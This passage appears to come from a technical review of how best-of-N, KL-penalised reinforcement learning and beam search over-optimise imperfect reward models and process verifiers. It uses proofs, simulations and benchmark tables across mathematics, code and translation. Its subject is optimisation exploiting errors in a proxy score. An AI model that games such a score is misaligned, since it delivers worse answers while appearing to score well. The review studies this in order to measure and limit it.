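Kwa and colleagues focus mainly on reinforcement learning, where developers often use a KL penalty to keep the trained model close to the reference model. They prove that this penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose one in 100 million of the reference model's answers scores at least 10,000. A model that returns such an answer once in 1,000 attempts, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, has an average score about 10 points higher. Its KL divergence from the reference model is only about 0.01 nats, and its average true reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, differs by at most 0.001. Best-of-64 cannot produce this model, because it can make an answer at most 64 times as likely.

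Kwa and colleagues then examined two real reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one with 1.4 billion parameters, to see whether their scores were heavy-tailed. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 passages written by a language model. The distributions mostly looked close to normal, although Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

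Because random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, the researchers also used an optimisation method to search for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the language model would practically never write it. Returning it 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02 and require a KL divergence of more than 13 nats. This is the opposite of the heavy-tailed case, where a tiny KL divergence is enough to produce an enormous score.

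The evidence is encouraging but indirect. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed, and Kwa and colleagues measured only scores. They also say that errors in practice are probably not independent of quality. If errors depend on quality, even normally distributed errors can be harmful.

### Errors that are larger on bad answers

A reward model may score right answers consistently and wrong ones erratically. Suppose that half of the answers are right and that scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for right answers, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for wrong ones. A right answer then outscores a wrong one 81% of the time.

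An answer that scores 1 has a 77% chance of being right, but at a score of 3 the chance is only 6%. This is because a right answer scores 3 only with an error of four standard deviations, while a wrong answer needs an error of three. Above a score of about 2.3, which roughly one answer in 120 exceeds, an answer is more likely to be wrong than right. A large enough search will therefore almost always return a wrong answer, even though the reward model ranks most pairs correctly.

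Gui and colleagues prove that if errors are normally distributed, with a spread that depends on the true reward and is widest at one level of it, best-of-N converges to that level as N grows. If errors are most spread out for the best answers, the search keeps improving towards the maximum true reward. If they are most spread out for worse-than-average answers, the search eventually does worse than picking an answer at random, which cannot happen when errors are independent of the true reward.

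When answers are either right or wrong, a simpler test requires no assumptions about the errors. The top scores are misleading if a wrong answer is more likely than a right one to score that high. Q is then below the average at those scores, however the scores of right and wrong answers are distributed elsewhere.

### Simulated tests

Gui and colleagues checked the theory with simulated scores. They combined nine kinds of error, three distributions of true reward and six levels of correlation between score and true reward, from 0.5 to 0.95. For each of the 162 combinations they generated 20,000 sets of 512 candidates and tracked the true reward of the chosen answer as N rose to 512.

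In 24 of the 54 combinations where the true reward was spread evenly between two limits, the true reward showed a statistically clear rise and then fall. All 24 involved Student's t errors with 6 or fewer degrees of freedom, and these errors led to a fall at every level of correlation. Normal errors never led to a fall, and Laplace errors led to a plateau. With Student's t errors with 30 degrees of freedom, the true reward was still rising at N = 512. The theory predicts that it will eventually return to the average in this case too, but only at far larger budgets.

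A higher correlation delayed and reduced the fall but did not prevent it. With the heaviest-tailed errors, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak budget from 12 to 32. On a scale from 0 to 1, the drop from the peak to N = 512 shrank from 0.14 to 0.09.

In 12 further combinations, the errors were normally distributed but their size depended on the true reward. When the errors were larger on good answers, all six searches did best at the maximum budget of 512. When they were larger on bad answers, four of the six searches improved and then declined, peaking at budgets of 4, 6, 12 and 32 as the correlation rose from 0.5 to 0.8. The other two, with correlations of 0.9 and 0.95, had not declined by N = 512. The largest drop was 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, which left that search worse than random choice. One of the failing score functions ranked 83% of pairs correctly, so good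 average accuracy doesn't rule out large errors among the highest-scoring answers.

These simulations confirm the mathematics and show the budgets at which the effects become visible, but we cannot learn from them which kinds of error real reward models make.

### A survey of 65 pairs of task and reward model

To study real errors, Gui and colleagues used PPE, a public collection of answers from 2024. It contains 32 answers to each prompt, written by four language models: Llama 3 8B, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o mini. The prompts come from five benchmarks, with just over 500 from each: MATH (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MMLU-Pro (questions from many subjects), MBPP+ (short Python programming problems) and IFEval (instructions for which a program can check whether the answer complies).

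The researchers combined the five tasks with 13 trained reward models, giving 65 pairs. For each pair they calculated the tail excess, which here is the average correctness of the four top-scored answers to a prompt minus the average correctness of all 32. A negative value means that the top scores mislead. They found six negative values, all of them on MBPP+:

| Reward model on MBPP+ | Right program outscores wrong one | Tail excess | Peak budget | Drop from peak to N = 32 |
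|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | −0.014 | 2 | 0.059 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | −0.028 | 2 | 0.043 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | −0.039 | 1 | 0.045 |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | −0.068 | 1 | 0.076 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | −0.114 | 1 | 0.171 |
| Starling-7B | 39% | −0.157 | 1 | 0.165 |

A drop of 0.171 means about 17 fewer correct programs for every 100 problems. Only Eurus-7B showed a statistically clear rise followed by a fall. For four of the others, the peak budget was 1, so choosing by score was worse on average than picking an answer at random. The evidence is weaker for Skywork-Llama-8B and InternLM2-1.8B, where the gain from a smaller budget was not reliable after the researchers corrected for the number of pairs they tested.

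The first column shows that these reward models were poor at judging programs in general. Four of the six ranked pairs less accurately than chance, and the other two were barely better. A developer could have noticed the problem without examining the top scores. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that ranking accuracy was almost as good as the tail excess at predicting where a smaller budget would help. Their simulations show that a reward model can rank well overall and fail only at the top, but none of the six failures in the survey is a clear case of that.

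The spread of the top scores, which a developer can measure without knowing the correct answers, was a poor predictor of how far a model's performance would drop. Kwa and colleagues found Starling-7B's scores to be mostly light-tailed, yet the model had one of the largest drops on MBPP+. The two results are compatible because a developer cannot tell from the shape of the score distribution whether the highest-scoring answers are right or wrong.

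The highest-scoring wrong programs looked more polished than other wrong programs. They were about 13% longer and more often included a description of what the function does and an explanation outside the code. They were also slightly more likely to be valid Python, but less likely to include examples or checks of the program's output. These are correlations, so they do not establish that the reward models were responding to the polish itself.

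Whether the top scores were misleading also depended on which language model wrote the programs. For Eurus-7B, the tail excess was +0.130 on programs by Llama 3 8B and −0.127 on programs by Claude 3 Haiku. For each of the other five reward models, the tail excess was also positive with some language models and negative with others. A reward curve therefore describes one combination of reward model, language model and task, and a developer who replaces any of them has to measure it again.

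The results also depend on how many top answers are averaged. With the top two instead of the top four, the six negative values stayed negative and one more pair, on GPQA, became negative. With the top eight, the value for Eurus-7B rose just above zero. A wide average can conceal a problem. In the worked example, the tail excess is −0.44 for the top 2% of scores but +0.07 for the top eighth, which is equivalent to four answers out of 32.

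The survey is reassuring about the other four tasks, but only at small budgets. It used 32 answers per prompt, so it did not test best-of-64 or best-of-1,000 and could easily have missed a flaw in the top 0.1% of scores. Its language models and reward models are also about two years old, and current models write different answers. The survey therefore supports the claim that misleading top scores can be confined to one kind of task, but it is weaker evidence that programming is still that task.

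### Why results on grade-school mathematics differ

Gui and colleagues ran another test with larger pools of 256 answers per problem, generated by the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The problems included 1,319 from GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues' collection of grade-school word problems. Four reward models, with about 1 to 8 billion parameters, scored the answers. None showed a statistically clear fall on GSM8K at any budget up to 256. The only clear fall in the test was on competition mathematics, when a reward model was given the answers in an unusual format without the questions.

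Other studies do report falls in accuracy on GSM8K. Results can differ because of the size of the search. In the experiment by Cobbe and colleagues, accuracy began to fall only beyond 400 solutions per problem, which a pool of 256 cannot test. The reward curve also differs between studies because they use different reward models and language models. A verifier trained on a modest number of solutions may be unreliable at its highest scores, while a newer reward model is not.

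Whether a study reports over-optimisation also depends on its standard of evidence. With questions and answers in the usual format, measured accuracy on GSM8K peaked at budgets between 12 and 24 for all four reward models, and by N = 256 it was 0.003 to 0.007 lower. Gui and colleagues did not count these differences as falls because they were too small to distinguish from chance. A study that reported only the measured averages could present the same numbers as mild over-optimisation.

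## How distribution shift makes the score less reliable

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers trained or tested a model on and the data they use it on. Two kinds affect inference-time search.

Selection shift is the difference between the reference model's typical answers and the answers that the search selects. It is zero at N = 1, where the search returns a typical answer, and it grows with N even if every prompt is of a familiar kind. At N = 64, about half of the selected answers come from the top 1% of scores. A reward model trained on a random sample of answers therefore has few training examples like the answers that the search tends to select.

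Input shift occurs when the prompts, formats or generating models are unlike those used to train the verifier. It exists even at N = 1, when there is no search. For example, a reward model trained only on English answers to mathematics problems may give unreliable scores to legal advice in Hindi.

Lowering N reduces selection shift but leaves input shift unchanged. A developer can test for input shift by grading a random sample of answers from the new setting and comparing the grades with the scores. Selection shift needs a different test, because a random sample contains few answers with extreme scores.

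### Why a small average error gives little protection

Suppose a developer has measured a reward model's error on typical answers. Let Δ be the size of the gap between an answer's score and its true reward, and let e be the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average of Δ² over the reference model's answers. An upper limit on the average error among selected answers follows in four steps:

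1. Let w be the factor by which best-of-N changes an answer's probability. It lies between 0 and N, and its average over the reference model's answers is 1, because the new probabilities must also add up to 1.
2. The average error among selected answers equals the average of wΔ over the reference model's answers.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most e times the square root of the average of w².
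4. Since w is never more than N, w² is never more than Nw, so the average of w² is at most N.

average error among selected answers ≤ e √N

With e = 0.05, the limit is 0.1 at N = 4 and 0.5 at N = 100. At N = 400 it reaches 1, the largest error possible on a scale from 0 to 1, so it no longer rules out any possible error.

Step 4 gives a slightly loose limit. Using the exact density of the chosen quantile, N u^(N−1), gives an average w² of N²/(2N − 1), or roughly N/2. This lowers the limit at N = 100 from 0.5 to 0.35.

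Quite ordinary errors can come close to that limit. Suppose a reward model overrates 1% of answers by 0.5 and scores all the others exactly. Its root-mean-square error is √(0.01 × 0.25) = 0.05. If the overrated answers have the highest scores, the error among selected answers grows as follows:

| N | Chance of selecting an overrated answer | Average error of the selected answer's score |
|---|---|---|
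| 1 | 1% | 0.005 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.02 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.07 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.32 |

If the overrated answers were poor ones whose scores stayed low even after the extra 0.5, a large search would almost never select them. The value of e would still be 0.05, so a developer who knows only e cannot tell whether the errors are harmful.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues prove a related result for reinforcement learning in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). A reward model with a low enough average error guarantees a good outcome, but for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model can have that error and still lead training to a bad result. They also show that similar problems remain when developers penalise the trained model for moving away from the reference model.

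### Coverage and the best budget

Huang and colleagues combine the benefit of drawing more answers and the risk from errors in the score in one formula. They measure a search by its regret, which is how far the search's average true reward falls below that of some better way of answering, called the comparison. The comparison might be a system that always answers correctly.

The formula depends on how well the reference model covers the comparison's answers. The coverage coefficient C measures this by taking the ratio of each answer's probability under the comparison to its probability under the reference model, then averaging that ratio over the comparison's answers. A larger C means poorer coverage. If the reference model is right 5% of the time and the comparison draws only from those correct answers, in the same relative proportions as the reference model, every ratio is 20 and C = 20.

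No selection method can fully avoid the effect of errors in the score. Huang and colleagues prove that for any method, and any C of at least 16 that the prompt allows, there is a case in which the regret is at least ¼ e √C. With C = 20 and e = 0.05, the regret in that case is at least about 0.056. Drawing more answers does not lower this bound, because the method never observes the true reward.

For best-of-N with rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that once N is large enough, the regret is at most a constant multiple of

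C log(1/e) / N + e √N

The part of the bound that shrinks as N grows reflects the risk that none of the candidates is as good as the comparison's answers. The part that grows with N is the square-root limit derived above. The table uses C = 20 and e = 0.01 and sets the unknown constants to 1, so it shows the shape of the bound but does not predict actual losses.

| N | Risk of missing good answers | Risk from errors in the score | Total |
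|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 1.02 |
| 300 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| 700 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| 3,000 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

The best N is proportional to (C log(1/e)/e)^(2/3), so it rises when coverage is poorer and falls when the score is less accurate. At that N, the bound on the loss is proportional to e^(2/3), apart from a logarithmic factor, so making the reward model eight times more accurate lowers the bound only about fourfold.

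No proof could tighten this bound much. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the regret of best-of-N grows in proportion to e√N, because rare answers with undeservedly high scores turn up once N is large. They also show that for any N a developer chooses, there is a case with good coverage in which the regret is at least about e^(2/3). For e = 0.001, that is about 0.01, or ten times the error. Best-of-N has only one setting, N, which controls both how many good answers the search finds and how heavily it relies on the score. The pessimistic algorithm they propose instead has a separate setting for each.

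Best-of-N has a better guarantee if no answer is more than M times as likely under the comparison as under the reference model. The risk of missing good answers then falls as exp(−N/M). Tasks with only right and wrong answers meet this condition. In the example where the reference model is right 5% of the time, M is 20. With e = 0.01 and the constants again set to 1, the total is lowest near N = 90, at about 0.11, compared with 0.40 in the table.

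All these results concern worst cases, in which the errors fall where they do the most damage. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the mean squared error may not be the best measure of a reward model, so their bounds may be too cautious. For example, a reward model that gives every answer half its true reward has a large mean squared error, but best-of-N would always choose the best candidate, because the scores still rank the candidates correctly.

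Their own experiments show how much better the outcome can be. They ran best-of-N on answers from a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, with N = 8,192. At that N, even an e of 0.02 would make e√N greater than 1. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy relative to a single draw fell by about 6% with a reward model of 1.4 billion parameters, but rose by 4%, 12% and 13% with three larger ones. This comparison does not show whether a smaller N would have done better.

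### Changing only the input format

An experiment by Gui and colleagues shows input shift and selection shift acting together. They took 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems and had reward models score the same answers in four formats:

- The usual format has the question in the user's turn of a conversation and the answer in the assistant's turn.
- The answer-only format leaves out the question and puts the answer in the user's turn.
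- The masked format keeps both turns but replaces the question with "[Question omitted]".
- The shuffled format keeps both turns but pairs each answer with the question from a different problem.

The answers and their correctness never changed, so any difference in the results must come from the scores. The table gives the results for two reward models. The tail excess here is for the top 1% of scores, and the peak budget is the best budget tested.

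| Reward model | Format | Right answer outscores wrong one | Tail excess | Peak budget | Drop from peak to N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | Usual | 74% | +0.054 | 64 | 0.005 |
| Tulu-3 8B | Answer-only | 58% | −0.031 | 4 | 0.060 |
| Tulu-3 8B | Masked | 70% | +0.049 | 96 | 0.008 |
| Tulu-3 8B | Shuffled | 61% | +0.023 | 16 | 0.010 |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | Usual | 81% | +0.084 | 256 | none |
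| Skywork Qwen3-4B | Answer-only | 80% | +0.101 | 256 | none |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | Masked | 79% | +0.089 | 256 | none |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | Shuffled | 64% | +0.005 | 8 | 0.023 |

Only the drop of 0.060 (6 percentage points) is too large to be explained by chance. With the answer-only format, Tulu's peak budget fell from 64 to 4, or from 68 to 3 when the researchers calculated the result for every budget, including those between the tested values. The reward curve therefore began to fall at around the 75th percentile of scores, while in the usual format any decline was limited to roughly the top 1.4%.

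Input shift appears in the third column, which involves no search. Tulu ranked far fewer pairs correctly without the question, but best-of-4 still did better than a single draw. The loss appeared only when a larger N led to selecting responses from the part of the score range where the new format had made the scores misleading.

The missing question alone does not explain the failure. Tulu had no question in the masked format either, yet its peak budget was 96 and its top scores remained informative. The answer-only format also moved the answer into the user's turn, and Gui and colleagues call this template change an important confound. They did not test a format that moved the answer but kept the question, so the experiment cannot show how much the template contributed.

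Grading may account for part of the loss. The grading program looked for a final answer in a box, a standard convention in mathematical typesetting. In the answer-only format, Tulu's top 1% of answers were 2.6 percentage points less likely than the rest to contain a box, while in the usual format they were 8.4 points more likely. Some of the selected answers may have been marked wrong because the program could not find the result.

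The Skywork model's accuracy was still rising at N = 256 in every format except the shuffled one, where the decline was too small to distinguish from chance. Tulu also showed no clear decline on grade-school problems in the answer-only format, although it ranked only 57% of those pairs correctly. An unfamiliar format can therefore lower the peak budget sharply, depending on the reward model and the task.

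### New wording, subjects and languages

Most other measurements of input shift compare pairs of answers without any search, so they show how much less reliable the scores become before selection adds to the problem.

*Generalization Analogies* (2023) tested reward models on 69 distribution shifts. One model that had learned to judge answers to Python programming instructions was 84% accurate on questions about US history, but the paper calls such strong results misleading. Some of its tests were designed to detect specific ways a reward model might learn the wrong lesson.

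Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, found that in the mathematics pairs of a popular benchmark, the correct solution always had its result in a box, while the incorrect one always gave its result under the heading "Answer". When the researchers swapped the two formats, the reward models' accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%, so some of their apparent accuracy had come from the formatting.

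The same researchers tried 28 kinds of change that should not affect which answer is better, including paraphrases, typing errors and extra spaces around punctuation. A reward model they trained in the standard way ranked 87% of reasoning pairs correctly before the changes and 66% after them. Training it to give similar scores to paraphrases reduced this drop in accuracy from 21 points to 16 on reasoning, and from 15 to 8 on chat. Some of the changes were deliberately misleading, such as adding the comment "bad" to every line of the correct program, so the averages probably overstate the effect of everyday variation.

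A reward model can also become less reliable when the subject changes. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model for mathematics, on a benchmark for judging solutions in several subjects. The model's combined score was 55.5 in mathematics, 36.4 in physics and 22.8 in biology. Further training with examples from planning problems raised the biology score to 29.6 but did not improve the physics score. Unfamiliarity may not account for the whole gap, because the biology solutions may be harder to judge.

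The best type of verifier may also differ between subjects. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared process reward models with outcome reward models, which score a solution only as a whole. In mathematics, the process reward models were better at choosing among 16 solutions when both types gave a score directly. That advantage disappeared on a benchmark covering 14 subjects, even though both types had training data from all of them. The most dependable verifier across subjects was an outcome reward model that wrote a critique before giving its verdict.

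Lee and colleagues trace some of the failures to a shift they introduced themselves. They trained process reward models to write critiques, and kept a critique as training data only if it agreed with the known labels for the steps. Critiques of long solutions often failed this check, so the training solutions ended up shorter than the test solutions. The verifier's improvement over majority voting tended to be smaller in subjects with a larger length mismatch (correlation −0.63). With only 14 subjects, this is suggestive evidence at best, and two attempts to correct the mismatch neither reduced it much nor improved the results.

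Language affects the level of the scores as well as their order. *mR3* (2025) reports that existing reward models perform worse in other languages than in English. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, had eight evaluators score the same content in 23 languages, using professional human translations. The content tended to score higher in languages with less text on the web. One reward model ranked 93% of English safety pairs and 87% of Ukrainian ones correctly, so it looked fairly reliable in both. But with a single pass mark for all languages, it accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones.

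A uniform rise in the scores for one language affects best-of-N only when the candidates are in different languages. If a model occasionally switches to a language that the reward model scores higher, those answers gain an advantage unrelated to their quality, and a larger N makes it more likely that the candidates include one. Input shift can therefore create undeserved high scores, and selection shift then magnifies their effect.

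### New generating models

Developers often replace the language model that writes the answers and keep the verifier. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 language models in both roles, which gave 225 combinations. Each verifier received a problem and a solution, wrote out its reasoning, and accepted or rejected the solution. The verifiers were prompted general-purpose models with no special training as reward models.

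Verifiers were much worse at catching the mistakes of stronger models. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Every generating model attempted the same problems, so differences in problem difficulty do not explain the gap. Weaker models more often made surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, while stronger models tended to build a consistent argument on an early mistake.

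To see the effect on selection, suppose half of the candidates are right and the verifier accepts 90% of the right ones. If it rejects 68% of the wrong ones, 74% of the accepted answers are right. If it rejects only 17% of the wrong ones, 52% of the accepted answers are right, which is barely better than choosing at random. A stronger generating model would produce more right answers, so the final accuracy could still rise, but the verifier would contribute much less to it.

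The experiment used models from 2024 and 2025, and today's verifiers are stronger. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that models that were better at solving problems were generally better at verifying solutions, but this extra ability made little difference on the hardest problems.

A weaker generating model does not always make selection easier. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) used a process reward model called ImplicitPRM to choose among answers to 500 competition mathematics problems. As N rose from 8 to 64, accuracy increased from 59.4% to 62.8% with answers by Llama-3.1-8B, but fell from 19.0% to 17.6% with answers by the weakest of the three generating models. The decline was only seven problems and could be due to chance. Another process reward model, Math-Shepherd, improved from 24.6% to 33.2% on the weakest model's answers, so a larger search could still help with answers of that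 quality.

Using the same model to write and judge answers avoids an unfamiliar generating model, but the model may be more likely to accept its own mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models that answered questions about medical images and then judged wrong answers without being told which model had written them. For all six, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high when the answer was their own. A verifier that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would therefore accept between 70% and 90% of its own. The comparison adjusted for how lenient each verifier was in general and how hard each model's mistakes were to spot.

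## Searching step by step: errors in judging unfinished reasoning

Unlike best-of-N, which scores finished answers, beam search scores unfinished ones and drops those that score badly. A scoring error can therefore remove a good answer before the language model has finished writing it. Researchers documented this kind of failure in machine translation before beam search became common in mathematical reasoning.

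### Wider beams and worse translations

A neural translation system writes a sentence one token at a time. It scores a translation by the probability its network assigns to the whole sentence. Beam search keeps the k most probable unfinished translations at each stage, where k is the beam width. A wider beam generally finds more probable sentences.

More probable sentences turned out not to be better. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, found that in almost all cases quality peaked at a beam width of 30 to 50 and then fell, mainly because wider beams produced shorter translations. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018) puts the turning point lower, at 5 or 10.

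*Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) reports that widening the beam from 10 to 1,000 on a Russian–English system lowered its BLEU score by more than 20 points. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches human ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. With the wider beam, the system's translations had less than a third as many words as the human ones, and 37.3% were empty.

Short sentences have an advantage because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. A correct translation of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.6, has a total probability of about 0.00004. If the network gives a probability of 0.001 to stopping immediately, the empty translation is 27 times as probable. A narrow beam usually drops the empty translation because many first words are more probable than stopping. A beam of 1,000 is wide enough to keep it, and the empty translation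 then outscores everything else.

A per-word reward, tuned at a beam width of 1,000, recovered 22 BLEU points at that width. The corrected wide beam beat the uncorrected beam of 10 by 0.8 points, though it was still slightly worse than the best corrected version. The flaw was therefore mostly in the score. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, reports that Stahlberg and Byrne linked the short translations to fewer search errors, or failures to find the most probable sentence. The survey compares relying on a narrow beam to "fighting fire with fire", because one error merely hides another.

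### Steering reasoning with a process reward model

In reasoning, each stage of the search usually adds a whole step of a solution, and a process reward model scores the candidates. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, use a simple version in which each stage ranks N candidates, keeps the best k and has the language model write N/k continuations of each.

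The search cannot return to a path it has dropped, even if the scorer makes no more errors. The language model might rediscover the same idea from another starting point, but it often cannot undo an earlier mistake that all the surviving solutions share.

Even a small risk of discarding the correct path at each stage adds up over a long solution. If only one path is correct and each stage keeps it with probability 0.95, it survives 20 stages only 36% of the time. Best-of-N doesn't discard partial solutions, so a correct solution with an odd-looking third step can still be chosen on its final score.

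### Why the partial solutions become unfamiliar

Selection shift also compounds with each successive choice. When a search chooses among eight continuations at each of ten stages, a partial solution can become up to 8^10 (about a billion) times as likely as in ordinary sampling. If the scorer was trained on ordinary samples, its training data probably contained nothing similar.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example. An answer consists of 40 choices, each 0 or 1. Only answers that begin with twenty 0s earn any reward, and among these one secret answer earns far more than the rest. The scorer is exact for the first 20 choices, but after that it gives the same score to every continuation of the twenty 0s.

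The reference model begins with twenty 0s only about once in a million attempts. The scorer's relative error, averaged over the reference model's partial answers, is therefore only about one in a million. But a search that follows the scores goes straight to the twenty 0s, where the scores no longer help, so no method that relies on this scorer can do better than guess the last 20 choices.

A second mismatch is that process reward models often learn to predict how the reference model's unguided continuations turn out, but during a beam search the scorer also guides the later steps. The best continuation therefore matters more than the typical one.

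Rohatgi and colleagues show that beam search can fail for this reason even when every score is exact. Suppose an answer has 20 binary choices. If the first choice is 1, every continuation has a true reward of 1/512. If it is 0, one continuation in 1,024 has a true reward of 1 and the others have 0, so the average is 1/1,024. Beam search with any width up to 512 drops every answer that begins with 0, so its final answer has a true reward of only 1/512. Sampling complete answers in proportion to their true reward would give an average reward of at least 1/3.

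### Easy and hard problems

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared beam search with best-of-N on 500 competition mathematics problems. Both methods used Google's PaLM 2-S* model and the same process reward model, which was trained on continuations generated by PaLM 2-S*. Each method added up the scores of solutions that reached the same answer, then chose the answer with the highest total.

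Beam search was more accurate at small budgets but fell below best-of-N at large ones. The researchers then sorted the problems into five equal groups by how often the language model solved them in 2,048 attempts, and tried budgets of 4, 16, 64 and 256:

- In the two easiest groups, beam search became less accurate as the budget grew, while best-of-N did not.
- In the third and fourth groups, beam search was consistently better than best-of-N.
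- In the hardest group, neither method made much progress.

Snell and colleagues suggest that the scorer is mostly right about easy problems, so further optimisation mainly amplifies irrelevant features the scorer has learned. In their account, the reference model rarely solves harder problems on its own, so the scorer's guidance helps more than it harms. Some of the solutions support this explanation, since heavy search sometimes produced repetitive steps that added little information and sometimes produced solutions of only one or two steps, much like the short translations.

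Snell and colleagues also tried looking ahead, or writing a few more steps of each candidate before scoring it. This did worse than the other methods at the same total budget, probably because the extra steps used up computation. PaLM 2-S* is an old model, but they report that two other groups have since reproduced their main findings with open models.

### When guided search falls below repeated sampling

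Yu and colleagues compared beam search with repeated sampling, in which the language model writes several complete solutions. They used two models with 7 billion parameters, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, on grade-school and competition mathematics. The two scorers were a process reward model, trained to judge whether each step is correct, and a value model, which predicts the chance that a partial solution will end in a right answer.

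A problem counted as solved if any returned solution was correct. With one solution per problem, search guided by the process reward model beat repeated sampling by over 20 percentage points on the grade-school problems. By 16 solutions, guided search had fallen behind, and at 32 it was about 5 points lower.

The table shows the advantage, in percentage points, of guided search over repeated sampling when DeepSeekMath solves competition mathematics problems. Level 5 is the hardest. For the last two rows, the researchers left that level out of the training data.

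| Problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, not in training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
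| Level 5, not in training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Guided search had an advantage in this comparison because it wrote eight candidate steps for every path it kept, while repeated sampling wrote one. The losses were larger at the levels missing from the scorer's training, as expected from input shift. But the language model had not trained on those levels either, so the scorer may not account for all of the difference.

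To find the cause, the researchers continued each partial solution several times and called it valid if any continuation reached the right answer. This test is a little lenient, because a continuation can reach the right answer by luck. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches guided by the value model, the search had valid partial solutions to choose from at some stage but discarded them all. This happened most often when few candidates were valid.

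These results do not show that guided search gives users fewer correct answers. A user usually receives one answer, so something must pick the right solution from the many wrong ones that repeated sampling also produces. Repeated sampling works best when a reliable final check, such as a proof checker, is available. The need to choose one answer may also explain why Snell and colleagues, who measured the accuracy of the final answer, found beam search most useful on fairly hard problems.

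Falling behind repeated sampling is also not over-optimisation in itself, since both methods may still be improving. Another of the experiments comes closer to showing over-optimisation, because with the number of kept paths fixed at eight, generating more candidates at each stage did not help and sometimes reduced the share of problems solved.

### A formula for the useful number of candidates

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, try to calculate how wide a search should be. They consider one stage with N candidates, of which exactly one is right. Its quality exceeds that of the N − 1 wrong ones by D. Each score equals the candidate's quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The argument has three steps:

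1. The right candidate's error is zero on average, because it is a single draw.
2. The best-scored wrong candidate has been selected from N − 1, so its error is positive on average. For large N, it is about σ√(2 log(N − 1)).
3. The best wrong candidate therefore has the higher average score once σ√(2 log(N − 1)) exceeds D.

Solving for N gives the largest pool that they expect to be useful:

N = 1 + exp(D² / 2σ²)

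In their version of beam search, each of the k kept paths gets k continuations, so N = k² and the largest useful width is the square root of N, rounded down.

| D/σ | Largest useful pool | Largest useful width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 2.33 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 91 | 9 |

The limit rises very quickly with D/σ, so a modest improvement in the scorer allows a much larger search. The formula underestimates the limit, because √(2 log(N − 1)) overstates the average maximum of a finite number of normal errors. With exact averages, the limits for the last two rows would be about 60 and 450.

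### Two scorers on 5,975 questions

Dalal and colleagues then ran beam search on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, science, medicine and logic. They used two scorers, the process reward model Math-Shepherd and perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model. For perplexity, each language model scored its own solutions, and lower values counted as better. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly at each beam width.

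| Scorer | Language model | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Perplexity | Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Perplexity | Mistral-7B | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |
| Process reward model | Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| Process reward model | Llama-3.1-8B | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Process reward model | Mistral-7B | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |

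The choice of scorer clearly mattered. All three language models improved with the process reward model, by 3.4 to 8.9 points, but none improved meaningfully with perplexity. The declines of 5.4 and 3.9 points for Llama and Mistral could be due to chance, since the standard errors at width 4 are 3.4 and 2.7 points.

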